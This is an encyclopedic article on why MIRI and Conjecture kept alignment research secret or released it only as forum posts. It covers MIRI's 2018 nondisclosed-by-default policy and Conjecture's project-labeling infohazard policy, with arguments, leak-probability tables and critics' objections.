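# Alignment organizations that withheld research or published it informally: MIRI, Conjecture and the choice not to write papers

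## Who withheld research, and how alignment work normally reaches readers

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Much of it developed outside universities, in nonprofits, startups and the safety teams of AI companies, and its researchers have never settled on one way of publishing. Researchers in machine learning, the field that builds these systems, mostly write papers. They post a manuscript on a public server, submit it to a conference, and earn a reputation from the result. Two alignment organizations deliberately departed from this practice. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, decided in 2018 to keep most of its results internal. Conjecture, a startup in London, sorted its projects by secrecy from 2022 and released most of the work it didn't keep secret as posts on internet forums.

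Staff at MIRI and Conjecture worried that alignment results might accidentally contribute to capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful. A capability is something a system can do. For example, some language models can write a working program, while an older model could only finish sentences.

### MIRI

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to MIRI (2024), its staff spent most of the years since then working on the technical question of how to build AI far smarter than people without causing a catastrophe on the scale of extinction. Donors and foundations paid for the work. A summer fundraiser in 2015 raised $631,957 from 263 donors, and Soares (2015), then the executive director, called it the biggest MIRI had run. Two years later, MIRI (2017) put its annual budget at roughly $1.9 million. It was then receiving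 $1.25 million a year under a three-year grant from the Open Philanthropy Project, a large grantmaker. According to MIRI (2025), spending grew about fourfold to a peak of $7.7 million in 2020, when the team was at its largest, then fell to $5.4 million in 2022 and came to about $7.1 million in 2025.

MIRI became known for agent foundations, the mathematical study of reasoning, decision and goals in idealized agents. Its first research agenda, which Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein wrote in 2014, set out three challenges: designing an agent that reliably pursues the goals it has, making that agent tolerant of its programmers' mistakes (so that it does not deceive them or resist correction), and finding a way to specify goals worth pursuing. Soares and Fallenstein wanted theory before engineering because a system that only seemed to meet these challenges would not be enough. Its builders also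 needed to know why their confidence in it was justified.

Over the next few years MIRI published a lot of this theory. The best-known result is logical induction, from a 2016 paper on how a reasoner can assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or refuted. Standard probability theory is little help here because it requires every provable statement to have probability 1 from the start, however long the proof. The paper's algorithm treats probabilities as prices in a betting market and adjusts them so that no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profit while risking only a limited amount.

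MIRI's other main line of research was decision theory. In functional decision theory, an agent chooses the output of its decision procedure that would have the best consequences, counting every place where that same procedure runs. Suppose two copies of such an agent play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other but both do badly if both betray. Each copy cooperates because the other will compute the same output. In a strategy post, Soares (2018) also listed early statements of the corrigibility problem (how to build an AI that accepts correction) and a result on robust cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma played only once.

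As Soares acknowledged, none of this was of practical use to people training neural networks. Its purpose was what he called deconfusion, which meant making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense." He gave the example of infinity. At ten, he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if one subtracted infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. By twenty, he no longer was. He didn't have Georg Cantor's talent, but he had learned concepts that mathematicians had worked out since 1700. MIRI hoped to clear up similar confusion about words like "optimization" and "alignment."

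In the 2018 post, Soares announced that MIRI's research would be nondisclosed-by-default, meaning that results would stay internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them. He cited research speed as well as the danger of releasing results. MIRI had been cautious before then. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member whom he quotes, recalled that the group had tried "paranoidly" to make sure logical induction was safe before releasing it. The new policy also covered a different kind of work. In 2017 MIRI had begun hiring software engineers for new research directions, including a search for alternatives to the standard methods of training neural networks, and Soares said the technical details would not be coming out anytime soon.

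In 2020 MIRI reported that this program had largely failed, and late that year it began to scale back its alignment research. Since 2023 it has focused on warning the public and researching how governments could halt the development of superintelligence. It still does a small amount of technical alignment work in-house.

### Conjecture

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture in March 2022 with five early employees. Most of the group came from EleutherAI, an online collective that built large language models and gave them away. Leahy and Black had helped found EleutherAI in 2020, and it released GPT-NeoX-20B, its largest model to date, a month before Conjecture formed. Despite its members' background in open release, Conjecture wrote some of the strictest secrecy rules in alignment research.

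Unlike MIRI, Conjecture was a business. In its launch announcement, Conjecture (2022) argued that a for-profit company that sold products could raise money faster than the alternatives and still leave researchers free. It raised about $10 million in 2022, and its investors included Nat Friedman, Patrick and John Collison, Andrej Karpathy and Sam Bankman-Fried. The founders kept complete control. In February 2024, *Conjecture: 2 Years* (Leahy, 2024) put the staff at 20.

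Conjecture expected today's training methods to produce the first AI of human-level generality, so its staff trained and studied large language models like those companies were building. MIRI's new program, by contrast, looked for foundations other than those methods. One Conjecture team worked on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained neural network. Another proposed thinking of language models as simulators of many different text-producing processes instead of as agents with goals. A third worked on the history and philosophy of alignment, and for a while the company ran Refine, an incubator for independent researchers. From late 2022 Conjecture moved toward what it called cognitive emulation, an attempt to build bounded, controllable systems that follow humanlike steps of reasoning, and by early 2024 it had put all its effort there.

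Conjecture based its secrecy rules on the idea of an infohazard. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) used "information hazard" for a risk that arises when true information spreads and causes harm or helps someone to cause it. The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen is a standard example. In *Internal Infohazard Policy*, Conjecture (2022) used the word much more narrowly, for information that would speed up the building of dangerous AI if it spread, such as code that trains neural networks faster. The company excluded embarrassing facts, threats to its reputation, and knowledge that hurts whoever hears it, which some people also call an infohazard. Under the policy, staff labeled every project as secret, private or public.

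### From memo to journal

An alignment result can reach readers by roughly four routes, and each buys a different kind of checking.

An internal memo is the easiest way to write up research. A researcher can write one in an afternoon, and the only people who check it are colleagues with permission to read it. Conjecture discouraged even memos for secret and private projects, where staff were to share information by word of mouth and keep it out of writing where possible.

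Alignment researchers also publish forum posts, mostly on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky started in 2009, or on the Alignment Forum, a sister site where only approved members can post directly. Authors decide when to publish and what checking to get first. That checking can be serious, as when Conjecture posted its infohazard policy after comments from Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger, Vanessa Kosoy, Yudkowsky and several other well-known alignment researchers. After publication, readers can comment and vote. When Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022) posted a retrospective on Conjecture's first eight months, the Alignment Forum copy drew five comments from three people. One of them, Ben Pace, praised the distinction between releasing things and making progress on alignment. Comments like this can be sharp and quick, but readers don't have to write them, and the work goes out before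 anyone has to answer them.

A preprint is a paper that its authors put on a public server before any journal or conference has accepted it. In computer science the server is nearly always arXiv. Moderators there check that a submission is on topic and looks like scholarly work, but not whether it is right, and this usually takes a few days at most. Writing the paper can easily take weeks or months after the research is done, because it needs a survey of earlier work, careful definitions, and experiments or proofs laid out so that strangers can follow them.

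Peer review is an additional step. At a large machine-learning conference such as NeurIPS, three or more anonymous reviewers typically read each submission, the authors reply, and a decision follows about four months after the deadline. Journals are often slower. Reviewers can miss errors or be wrong themselves, but they can reject a paper, and the authors do not choose them. Most authors post a preprint first, so review rarely delays readers by much, and skipping papers mainly saves the time it takes to write and polish them.

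Publishing informally may not save time, because posts can be slow to write too. In its retrospective, Conjecture (2022) regretted over-polishing a paper on interpretability and spending months on work whose single main output was a forum post, *Simulators*. Researchers can also lose out personally. Conjecture's head of research, who had come from academia, wrote in *Intellectual progress in 2022* (2023) that he had learned a lot that year about how startups work but had much less to show in published papers.

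### Secret and informal are different choices

Keeping a result secret and publishing it informally are easy to confuse, perhaps because Conjecture did both at once. Secrecy limits who may learn a result, while informal publication affects only the form in which the public receives it. Conjecture's own policy counted LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the open channels of EleutherAI's chat server as public outlets, and staff had to assume that anything they shared there would remain public permanently.

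The usual reasons for withholding research differ from the usual reasons for publishing it informally. Fear of helping capabilities researchers is a reason to withhold a result, but hardly a reason to prefer a post to a paper, since they can read either. The one qualification is that a post on a specialist forum may well attract less attention than a conference paper. Bostrom's typology, as *Types of information hazards* sets it out, includes attention hazards, in which pointing people toward a potent idea adds risk even if the idea is already known. The labor of writing papers is a reason to post rough notes, but it does not by itself justify publishing nothing, unless even rough notes take too much work.

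In 2018, MIRI withheld some research and published other work informally. It closed off its new research directions, but two of its researchers, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, released *Embedded Agency*, a long and informal public account of agent foundations. Another result was unavailable to outsiders only because it had not been written up. Soares mentioned that he had stumbled on a solution to the original tiling agents problem, which concerns how an agent can trust a successor that reasons the way it does. He did not call the solution dangerous. He wrote that a paper would be out soon, "Or, at least, eventually," because he was not putting much time into papers.

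### Events, 2014 to 2026

- 2014: MIRI publishes its first research agenda, on agent foundations.
- 2016: MIRI researchers release the logical induction paper.
- December 2017: MIRI says that it is exploring new research directions and hiring engineers for them.
- November 2018: Soares announces that MIRI's research is now nondisclosed-by-default.
- Late 2020: MIRI reports that the research program it began in 2017 has largely failed, and starts to scale back its alignment research.
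- March and April 2022: Leahy, Black and Alfour form Conjecture and announce it publicly, naming the Alignment Forum as its main outlet.
- July 2022: Conjecture publishes its infohazard policy.
- November 2022: Conjecture publishes its eight-month retrospective and promises to release work faster.
- 2023: MIRI turns toward public warning and governance research.
- February 2024: Leahy says that Conjecture is "all in" on cognitive emulation.
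- December 2024: Conjecture publishes a roadmap for "cognitive software."
- September 2025: Yudkowsky and Soares publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which becomes a New York Times bestseller.
- December 2025: MIRI runs its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million. It raises $1.8 million from small donors and $1.6 million in matching funds.
- March 2026: Leahy announces that Conjecture is drawing to a close and joins ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence.
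- 2026: MIRI launches AI StopWatch, a channel for news and analysis about AI.

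## MIRI's case for keeping results internal by default

On Thanksgiving Day 2018, MIRI published a long strategy post under Soares's name. The post included a research update, a pitch to software engineers and a new rule on disclosure. Most results found at MIRI would now "remain internal-only unless there is an explicit decision to release those results," and MIRI would usually release a result only when it expected a specific benefit for safety.

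Publishing a result at MIRI now required a reason, whereas scientists ordinarily need a reason only to withhold one. Being harmless was not normally enough to justify publication. The rule was only a default, however, and a year later MIRI (2019) pointed to several new publications, including *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a paper about trained systems that end up with goals of their own, and a decision theory paper that *The Journal of Philosophy* had accepted. But much of MIRI's research remained private. In its review of 2018, MIRI said that it had kept more of the year's research private than Scott Garrabrant, who led the agent foundations work, had expected. Garrabrant had forecast the year's progress in each research area and then scored the published results against his forecasts. MIRI made no new forecasts for 2019 because it could not predict what it would disclose.

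The Axios article *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called MIRI's policy of keeping results internal by default "the most extreme reaction we've seen yet" to worries about publishing dangerous work.

Soares, who wrote the post with contributions from several colleagues, said he was trying to convey what he believed, not to offer an argument that would lead any rational person to the same policy. His reasons still form a better argument than fear of leaks alone.

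### Why early sharing seemed to do little good

MIRI's argument starts with the need to work quickly. Soares thought that AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI about as broadly capable as people) would probably cause a catastrophe if companies built it by brute force with methods nobody could interpret. He didn't know how long humanity had, but many people at MIRI were alarmed by how fast machine learning had recently advanced. On this view, every week a researcher spends on something other than research leaves less time to prevent the catastrophe.

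Soares doubted that sharing MIRI's research would help other people enough to justify the drawbacks, and he explained why with the history of electromagnetism. Michael Faraday discovered a wide range of electromagnetic effects, guided by an intuition that he could pass on only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell later expressed the same understanding in a few equations. Most working scientists lost nothing by waiting for the equations instead of reading the notebooks. Soares wrote that MIRI's current research was at best like the notebooks, and he was not keen to push it on anyone until it was much clearer.

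He had some evidence for this, beyond the fact that machine-learning researchers had no practical use for MIRI's theories. People who read MIRI's papers and tried to work out the motives behind them often came away with deep misunderstandings, so he concluded that they had not been getting much from the papers anyway. He also expected progress to be serial, because people must resolve some confusions before they can resolve others, so a larger audience would not speed up progress in proportion to its size.

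Explaining research to a wide audience takes a lot of work, because a researcher has to translate new ideas into language that other people already use and defend intuitions that may be right but are not yet easy to defend. Soares wanted his colleagues to treat this explaining as a secondary priority and go where the research led.

The Faraday story supports publishing rough work at least as well as it supports waiting, because, as Soares himself says, Maxwell got his equations by reading Faraday. Faraday published his experiments for more than two decades, and Maxwell was in his twenties when he began to turn them into mathematics. The notebooks were useless to most people but very valuable to Maxwell, a stranger whom Faraday could not have picked out in advance.

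Writing can also help research. Soares acknowledged that the team became less confused while writing the logical induction paper. A year into the new policy, MIRI said that *Risks from Learned Optimization* had significantly clarified MIRI's thinking. An internal write-up might bring some of this benefit, but only if somebody writes it as carefully as a skeptical stranger would demand.

### Interval arithmetic and probability theory

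So far this is a case for not bothering to publish. To argue that publishing could do harm, Soares compared two pieces of mathematics.

Interval arithmetic keeps track of rounding errors. A computer normally stores a number as a single approximate value, and the errors can build up unnoticed over a long calculation. In interval arithmetic, it stores a lower and an upper bound instead. If a quantity lies between 1.9 and 2.1, the square-root operation returns bounds of about 1.378 and 1.450, and the true answer must lie between them. This method takes careful thought to design, but it makes no computation faster, so its inventor could publish it without any risk of speeding up the matrix multiplications on which neural networks run. Soares said that if alignment results are like this, MIRI should spread them as widely as possible.

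Probability theory is the worrying comparison because probability and statistics were central to how people discovered machine learning, and researchers still use them to think about their algorithms. Yet probability theory does not by itself enable anyone to recognize a cat in a photograph, and an engineer can build an image classifier without thinking about it much. Pascal and Fermat laid its foundations in 1654 while working out how to divide the stakes of an unfinished game, a problem with no apparent connection to image recognition.

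Soares thought MIRI could not tell in advance which of the two its results would resemble. Deconfusion produces concepts, whose consequences depend on what other people later do with them. Researchers can run a new algorithm to see whether it trains networks faster, but they have no such test for a better understanding of what "optimization" means, because the dangerous application may be five or ten years and several further ideas away. He concluded that MIRI should be conservative and delay releases, possibly for a very long time.

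The analogy shows that harm is possible, but gives little idea of how likely it is. Soares called it "quite plausible" that the concepts behind alignment would also boost capabilities, but didn't estimate the probability. Taken alone, the argument would also apply to much of ordinary mathematics, which nobody proposes to hide. It is stronger for MIRI because its staff were looking for new foundations for optimization that would apply as broadly as gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, and be far easier to understand and align. They weren't trying to find something faster than gradient descent, but a general alternative to it is still a much more direct route to capabilities than a theorem about idealized gamblers. Caution about that line of work was reasonable given what MIRI knew in 2018. It's less clear why the same default should have applied to MIRI's research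 as a whole.

The case for keeping results internal also depends on how close AGI is. Soares noted that if deep learning was already close to AGI, MIRI's concepts would have little time to influence capabilities research, and most of their value would come from applying them directly to deep-learning systems. Leaks would therefore be most dangerous if AGI was far off. Soares said that people at MIRI disagreed about how near it was, and he would not commit to a policy that was safe only if AGI was near. Keeping results internal makes sense as a hedge, but if AGI was near, it would slow the delivery of MIRI's ideas to the people building deep-learning systems, who would need them quickly.

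### Thinking only shareable thoughts

The most original part of the argument is that the prospect of publishing can inhibit researchers' thinking before they have any results. Soares reported that many people at MIRI, himself included, flinched away from new insights unless they had already thought through how those insights might affect capabilities. Usually they had not, because doing so is hard work.

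A researcher who is 95 percent sure that an idea is harmless, but thinks it would be very bad if she were wrong, can't responsibly post it. If she expects to do all her research in public, she may learn to stop before such ideas are fully formed, and so never find out which of them were safe. Soares thought that his colleagues were avoiding a wide area in this way, and that it might contain most of the deep insights they were looking for.

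The new rule moved the safety check from before internal sharing to before wide distribution, so a researcher could discuss her results with colleagues before deciding whether they were safe to make public. Soares saw this as a benefit even when her original fear about safety turned out to be silly, because she had been able to think in the meantime.

His evidence came from closed retreats and research rooms, where participants knew that no idea would get out without a "lengthy and irritating bureaucratic process" and the backing of everyone involved. Researchers reported that they thought more freely there and took their brainstorming further. These are self-reports from people who already took the danger seriously, and a retreat also removes email and ordinary interruptions. The reports make the effect believable, but we can't tell from them how large it was or whether it led to better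 research.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI shared the post on LessWrong as *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018). Ben Pace commented that this argument had surprised him more than the others and asked whether it matched anyone's experience. David Manheim, from outside MIRI, replied that it did. He said people in biosecurity avoid talking publicly about how to prevent certain attacks because that could give bad actors ideas, and that having to keep what one thinks about separate from what one can discuss is a real burden.

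Soares also argued that secrecy helps researchers focus, though he did not consider this a major reason for it. He wrote that people doing early-stage science have often worked alone or far from their peers, and that it is hard to notice how much attention you give to an imagined audience until you promise yourself there won't be one. Pace found this persuasive and quoted the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck on how three years of isolated work in the 1940s gave him confidence in his own judgment. But Grothendieck is an odd model for a secrecy policy, because he later developed his best-known work in an open seminar near Paris and published thousands of pages of it. His example shows the value of working alone for a while, which doesn't require keeping the results secret afterward.

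### Waiting, and leaving outreach to others

Soares saw an advantage in waiting, which economists would call option value, because MIRI could publish a secret result later but could not take it back once published. MIRI's future staff would know more about where an idea had led. They could then decide which findings to develop further with differential technological development in mind, the strategy of advancing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. They could also choose an audience for each finding, such as the general public, another closed safety group, or a project with strong security and a commitment to the common good.

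Soares knew that waiting had drawbacks. The later a result comes out, the less time others have to build on it and the more likely someone is to duplicate the work. Keeping the option to publish later is also worthwhile only if MIRI's staff will learn something useful in the meantime. If they could not tell in 2018 whether a concept was dangerous, they needed a reason to expect that they could tell in 2021. Soares's reason was that it takes time to figure out where an insight leads. That is sensible for a concept the staff keep developing, but it doesn't help with one that they write down and set aside.

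MIRI could wait partly because it no longer considered outreach its job. Earlier, it had done far more persuasion than a typical mathematics group. By 2018, Soares had the impression that outreach and field-building made up most of the research activity inspired by concern about AGI. Direct work on the core problems was scarce, and he thought MIRI had a comparative advantage in it. He added that the wider field had begun to take AI risk seriously only after those arguing for it had become less confused themselves, so deconfusion might do more for persuasion in the long run than more outreach would.

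This is a defensible way to divide labor. Pace thought closed-by-default was "a very bad strategy" for outreach and field-building but made sense for a group aiming only at research progress. However, the premise also makes secrecy more harmful. Soares named only three other dedicated technical teams, at Berkeley, OpenAI and DeepMind. If direct research was so scarce, hiding one team's results took away much of what other researchers in the field could have built on.

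### The costs MIRI accepted

Soares listed five ways in which the policy would make MIRI's work harder:

- It would be harder to attract new researchers and to judge them, since MIRI would have fewer chances to try out collaborations.
- MIRI would do less to speed up other people's research.
- Visitors, remote scholars and researchers elsewhere would give it less useful feedback.
- Donors would find it harder to know whether the work deserved support.
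- Keeping secrets would bring social costs and logistical overhead.

He expected these drawbacks to be substantial. MIRI would work hard to offset the first, mainly through summer programs, internships, and workshops for programmers that it ran with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a closely linked nonprofit. The second did not worry him much because he thought the early work was of little use to others. But he admitted that a few outside researchers cared about the same confusions, and that losing collaboration with them was "a real cost and not worth dismissing." He invited them to get in touch or apply for a job. He wrote that MIRI would probably bear the other three drawbacks in full.

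The same drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier. Outreach now mattered less to its plans than it had before a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, which brought many leading AI researchers into the discussion of safety. Money had also become less of a constraint. According to its own review, MIRI raised just over $5.1 million in 2018 and spent about $3.75 million, so it could risk losing some donors. Even with the drawbacks, Soares expected the policy to speed up the research overall.

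Soares probably gave too little weight to the loss of feedback. An engineering team that works in secret can still test whether its machine runs. But Soares said that for the moment people had to judge MIRI's progress mostly from abstract arguments, with only weak support from working demonstrations. In research like that, criticism from people who don't share the group's assumptions is one of the few ways to discover a mistake, and he had no plan to make up for losing it.

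### Which reasons call for secrecy

Someone could accept most of Soares's reasons and still publish. For example, MIRI's researchers could have shared everything freely among themselves, checked the results for danger after a set time, and posted rough notes on whatever passed.

| Reason | Is it a reason to withhold results? | Would rough notes, released after a check, serve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Early ideas help few readers | No, only a reason to expect less from publishing | Yes |
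| Exposition takes time from research | No, only a reason to write less | Yes, if nobody polishes the notes |
| An imagined audience is distracting | Only while the work is going on | Mostly |
| Researchers avoid thoughts they could not share | Yes, until they agree to a release | Yes, if they keep a veto |
| A later decision will be better informed | Yes, for a time | Yes |
| An alignment insight may aid capabilities | Yes, perhaps indefinitely | Only if the check can detect the danger |

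Only the fear of aiding capabilities can justify keeping a finished result secret for good. Even that reason has a limit, because MIRI expected most of its impact to come from a clear theory that AI developers would one day adopt. A theory clear enough for them to use is also most likely to inspire capabilities research. Secrecy could delay the theory's release or narrow its audience, and either might be valuable. But MIRI couldn't have kept the theory from AI developers altogether without giving up most of the good it hoped to do.

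As written, MIRI's rule already resembled the alternative, since it allowed free discussion inside and release afterward. But if nobody made a decision about a result, it stayed internal, and Soares set no date for looking at it again. Release needed an explicit decision and usually a specific benefit, and in the rest of the post Soares urged researchers not to spend time on exposition. A harmless and mildly useful result could easily stay internal for years without anyone having judged it dangerous. Soares's own solution to the tiling agents problem was waiting for a write-up when he announced the rule.

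Soares could reply that a scheduled review would bring back the inhibition he was trying to remove, because researchers would know their private remarks were due to be published. A veto should address most of that worry. MIRI seems to have found that releasing work need not be difficult. In 2019 it said that it prided itself on minimizing bureaucracy and respecting its researchers' judgment, and that Soares had expressed similar thoughts about nondisclosure. If everyone on a project thought the work should obviously be public, it could be released.

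The promise of free internal discussion also had exceptions. Jessica Taylor, who did research at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, recalled in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* that researchers were told not to ask what their colleagues were working on, since an honest answer might reveal that someone had a secret project. They were supposed to talk to an executive, who could connect people with similar projects. This is one critic's memory of the period before the 2018 announcement, but *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* describes something similar on a later project. Soares would not tell the team about most of his detailed models because they were too close to capabilities insights. Where such limits applied, MIRI had the drawbacks of secrecy without the open conversation that was supposed to make up for them.

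### Objections from readers in 2018

The best criticism in the thread came from readers who liked MIRI. Donald Hobson pointed out that Soares had not considered trainees. He thought AGI was probably far enough away that many of the people who would make the breakthroughs were not researchers yet. A bright student who might join MIRI in five years would want to read its current work to test her ability and start thinking along the right lines. Hobson accepted that MIRI should not broadcast its discussions live. He suggested that it post material once it understood an area well enough to be confident the material was safe, and if a formal paper took too long, "any rough scraps will still be read by the dedicated." Posting rough notes almost completely answers the argument that exposition takes too much time. Hobson's point about trainees also weakens the argument that few people would benefit,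 because he was not thinking of average machine-learning researchers.

The commenter TurnTrout was planning a dissertation on low-impact AI, corrigibility and related problems. He understood the policy and thought it might be beneficial, but said it would be frustrating to duplicate what MIRI already knew about some new approach to optimization. Soares had conceded the general point about duplication. Secrecy also hides failures, which are often safer to share than successes and can save other people months of work. A later forum post, *a quick list of some problems in ai alignment as a field*, complained that for some research areas nobody really knew what MIRI had tried or how it had gone.

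John Maxwell argued that one alignment team might overlook a fatal flaw that several teams would not all miss. He compared this to a NASA practice in which three independent teams build the same software system from one specification, and the final system goes with the majority when the three versions disagree. Any one version will have bugs, but all three are unlikely to have a bug in the same place. NASA's teams work separately, so his argument allows for privacy while research is under way, but it is an objection to never comparing the results.

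Nobody from MIRI answered these objections in the thread, and nobody answered a commenter called rk, who asked whether a person could consistently think that fundamental insights into intelligence might call for caution while research on aligning systems like today's might be safe to publish. The second kind of research, rk suggested, could not contribute much to the more dangerous kind of AI. This was in effect a proposal to set the default separately for each type of research. MIRI did something close to this for at least one person. Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization*, joined in 2019 to work on aligning systems built with machine learning, and MIRI agreed that his research would stay public by default.

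## Conjecture's rules for deciding what to keep secret

Conjecture decided what to keep secret one project at a time. In its infohazard policy, the company assumed that some staff would find ways to make AI systems more capable while looking for ways to align them. It wanted to contain those discoveries without stopping its researchers from talking to each other. "99% of ideas are not solutions, they are brain food," it wrote, meaning that most ideas are valuable only because they help other people think.

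Conjecture published its policy in July 2022, partly so that outsiders could shame the company if it broke its rules. It also hoped other organizations would adopt similar ones. Researchers at two companies with matching rules could speak more freely, because each would know what the other was allowed to repeat.

### From idea to release

The policy covers only information about AI capabilities. Conjecture gave five examples. Three are leaks of code, techniques or theories that help train neural networks faster. In the other two, outsiders learn that Conjecture is using a published technique for faster training, or that it is interested in one. The technique is already public, but the company's interest might draw attention to it.

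Only named individuals, who could include people outside the company, were allowed to know about a secret project. A private project was open to a more loosely defined group, such as everyone at Conjecture, or Conjecture and Redwood Research, another alignment organization. Staff were to use the private label sparingly because its boundaries were vague. Anyone could know about a public project.

If a researcher on a public interpretability project at Conjecture thought of an experiment that might also speed up training, she was supposed to take it to the project leader or to the "infohazard coordinator," Connor Leahy, the chief executive. They could split off a secret project to find out how dangerous the idea was. Anyone could ask for a project to start as secret, and Leahy needed a good reason to refuse. Any project that "could conceivably lead to capabilities progress" was supposed to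 start that way. But Conjecture also told staff that they could freely discuss an idea that helped alignment and had only a low probability of boosting capabilities. Many ideas fit both descriptions, so a lot depended on the judgment of whoever had the idea.

Each secret project has an access document that lists everyone who knows about it and anything they may tell a wider group. Leahy is on every list. To bring in a colleague, a member talks to the project leader and then gives the other members a chance to object. Leahy settles any dispute. He can also veto a choice that everyone else supports, though he is supposed to do so only if he has private information against it.

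If the experiment turns out to be harmless, every member and Leahy must agree before the project can become private. To make it public, all the members must agree and then consult trusted people outside the company, and a strong majority of those people must approve. Conjecture was still recruiting these reviewers when it published the policy, and named Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth among those it was considering.

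Making a project secret requires agreement from fewer people. Whoever proposes the change has to persuade the coordinator and, usually, the project leader. Conjecture still advised against doing this often, since hiding something people have already seen can attract attention to it.

Anyone who deliberately leaks a secret, including a founder, loses their job immediately. Leahy decides whether a leak was deliberate, unless he is the suspect, in which case Gabriel Alfour does. Conjecture promised to be lenient about honest mistakes because it wanted staff to report them quickly. It was mainly worried about careless talk and left protection against spies to later policies. Its advice to staff included not bragging to romantic interests and remembering that Google Docs keeps deleted text in a file's history.

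The policy gave staff much less help in deciding what was dangerous. Beyond the five examples, it relied on a conversation between the project leader and Leahy. Conjecture said it would write better guidelines after trying the policy for some months.

### How many people can keep a secret

Conjecture kept secrets even from its own employees because, as it put it, "trust does not scale." If each of *n* people independently keeps a secret with probability *p*, the probability that they all keep it is *p*ⁿ. Conjecture calculated this for 30 people, and the table adds smaller groups.

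| People who know | Each 99% reliable | Each 95% reliable | Each 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 77% | 59% |
| 10 | 90% | 60% | 35% |
| 20 | 82% | 36% | 12% |
| 30 | 74% | 21% | 4% |

*Probability that nobody leaks the secret*

Conjecture concluded that secrets shared with the whole company "will leak out." That fits the 95 and 90 percent columns, but if each person is 99 percent reliable, a group of 30 keeps its secret about three times in four.

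The same formula gives the largest group that can share a secret with at most a 10 percent chance of a leak. If each person is 99 percent reliable, *n* can be no more than ln 0.9 / ln 0.99, or about 10.5, so the limit is ten people, who have a 9.6 percent chance of a leak. If each person is 95 percent reliable, the limit is two. A company of 30 could stay under 10 percent only if each employee were about 99.65 percent reliable.

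Conjecture's figures are too pessimistic in one respect, because they assume that colleagues act independently. Real colleagues have the same training and the same managers, so they tend to be careful or careless together. If each person's reliability stays the same, this makes it more likely that nobody leaks. In the extreme case, where all 30 people either keep the secret or leak it together, the chance of keeping it is 99 percent, the same as for one person.

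Sharing a secret with fewer people could make each of them less likely to keep it. Conjecture noted that someone who feels stressed or isolated is more likely to talk, and that most of its employees, who were generally young and mostly immigrants, got most of their social life from coworkers. For example, cutting a group from ten people to five would raise the chance of a leak from 9.6 to about 14 percent if it lowered each person's chance of keeping the secret from 99 to 97 percent. Conjecture suggested not assigning anyone only to secret projects, or telling a trusted friend just the outline, but didn't guarantee either.

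The calculation also doesn't specify how long the secret must be kept. If each person has a 99 percent chance of keeping a secret in any one year, ten people have about a 60 percent chance of keeping it for five years. Conjecture recognized that secrets get harder to keep over time, and said this matters less to people who expect AGI soon.

### Labels compared with a single default

Conjecture's researchers on secret projects couldn't talk freely even to most of their colleagues, whereas MIRI's default was partly meant to let researchers do so. Ideally, nobody without a need to know would learn how many secret projects Conjecture had.

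Conjecture could make a harmless project public from the start, so publishing its results didn't need the explicit decision that MIRI required. But making a secret project public was probably harder than at MIRI, because it took unanimous agreement inside and a strong majority outside. Conjecture planned to review the policy and update the access lists every quarter, but it set no date for reconsidering whether each secret should stay secret. It labeled whole projects because a few large secrets are easier to track than many small ones, and it accepted that this would keep some harmless material secret.

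Labeling by project suited Conjecture's experiments better than it would have suited MIRI's theory, because labels only work if someone can tell roughly how dangerous a project is when it begins. That is more realistic for a method for training networks faster, Conjecture's typical hazard, than for the abstract concepts MIRI was developing, which Soares thought might prove dangerous only years later.

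### Objections to the procedure

A reader from Lightcone, the team that runs LessWrong, commented that Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* was thoughtful. But the reader worried that it would slow everything down, because consensus decisions are slow and outside reviewers can take months over something that should take days. The reader suggested letting one person decide, possibly with a way for a group to overrule them, and getting reviewers to promise an answer within a month.

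The same reader expected Leahy to become a bottleneck, because someone with power over many projects but little daily contact with them tends to delay them all. The reader proposed deadlines for the coordinator: the same day for a question about sharing a private project with someone, two days for adding a collaborator to a secret one, and five working days for an opinion on changing a label. The reader also recommended that two people know all the secrets, since otherwise Leahy would have nobody to discuss the company's whole strategy with.

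Another commenter noticed that a secret gets harder to declassify as more people learn it, because each of them has a veto. If ten people would each independently agree to a release with 95 percent probability, the chance that they all agree is only about 60 percent. But a secret known to many people is also more likely to have leaked already, so the rule makes release hardest where secrecy does the least good. Requiring a large majority instead of unanimity would fix most of this.

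Conjecture didn't reply in the thread. The closest thing to an answer is in its policy, under which staff must not discuss a secret project with someone they meet at a social event, even if that person has a relevant idea and they may never get another chance. Conjecture wrote that the process takes time and that this "is a feature and not a bug." The delay makes sense for casual conversations, when people are most likely to say too much, but it doesn't justify holding back a finished and harmless result for months.

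A year later, in *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes*, former Conjecture researcher Beren (2023) described problems he had seen himself, though he didn't name the organizations. He had once been fairly convinced by the case for secrecy, but he came to think that secrecy isolated colleagues and turned access to secrets into a mark of status. Conjecture had tried to prevent the status problem by stating that access was no sign of rank and that a junior engineer might know things a senior one did not. Beren also expected any group of trusted reviewers to be swamped with requests and warned that leaders could abuse the rules.

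He had often heard people describe an idea as extremely infohazardous, then learned when they explained it that it had been in the machine-learning literature for years, with mixed results. People who think an idea is dangerous have little reason to search the literature, since they don't plan to pursue it, and they often don't test it either. Conjecture's rules did nothing to correct such mistakes, because a project started as secret if it might conceivably help capabilities, and nobody had to check whether the idea was new or whether it worked.

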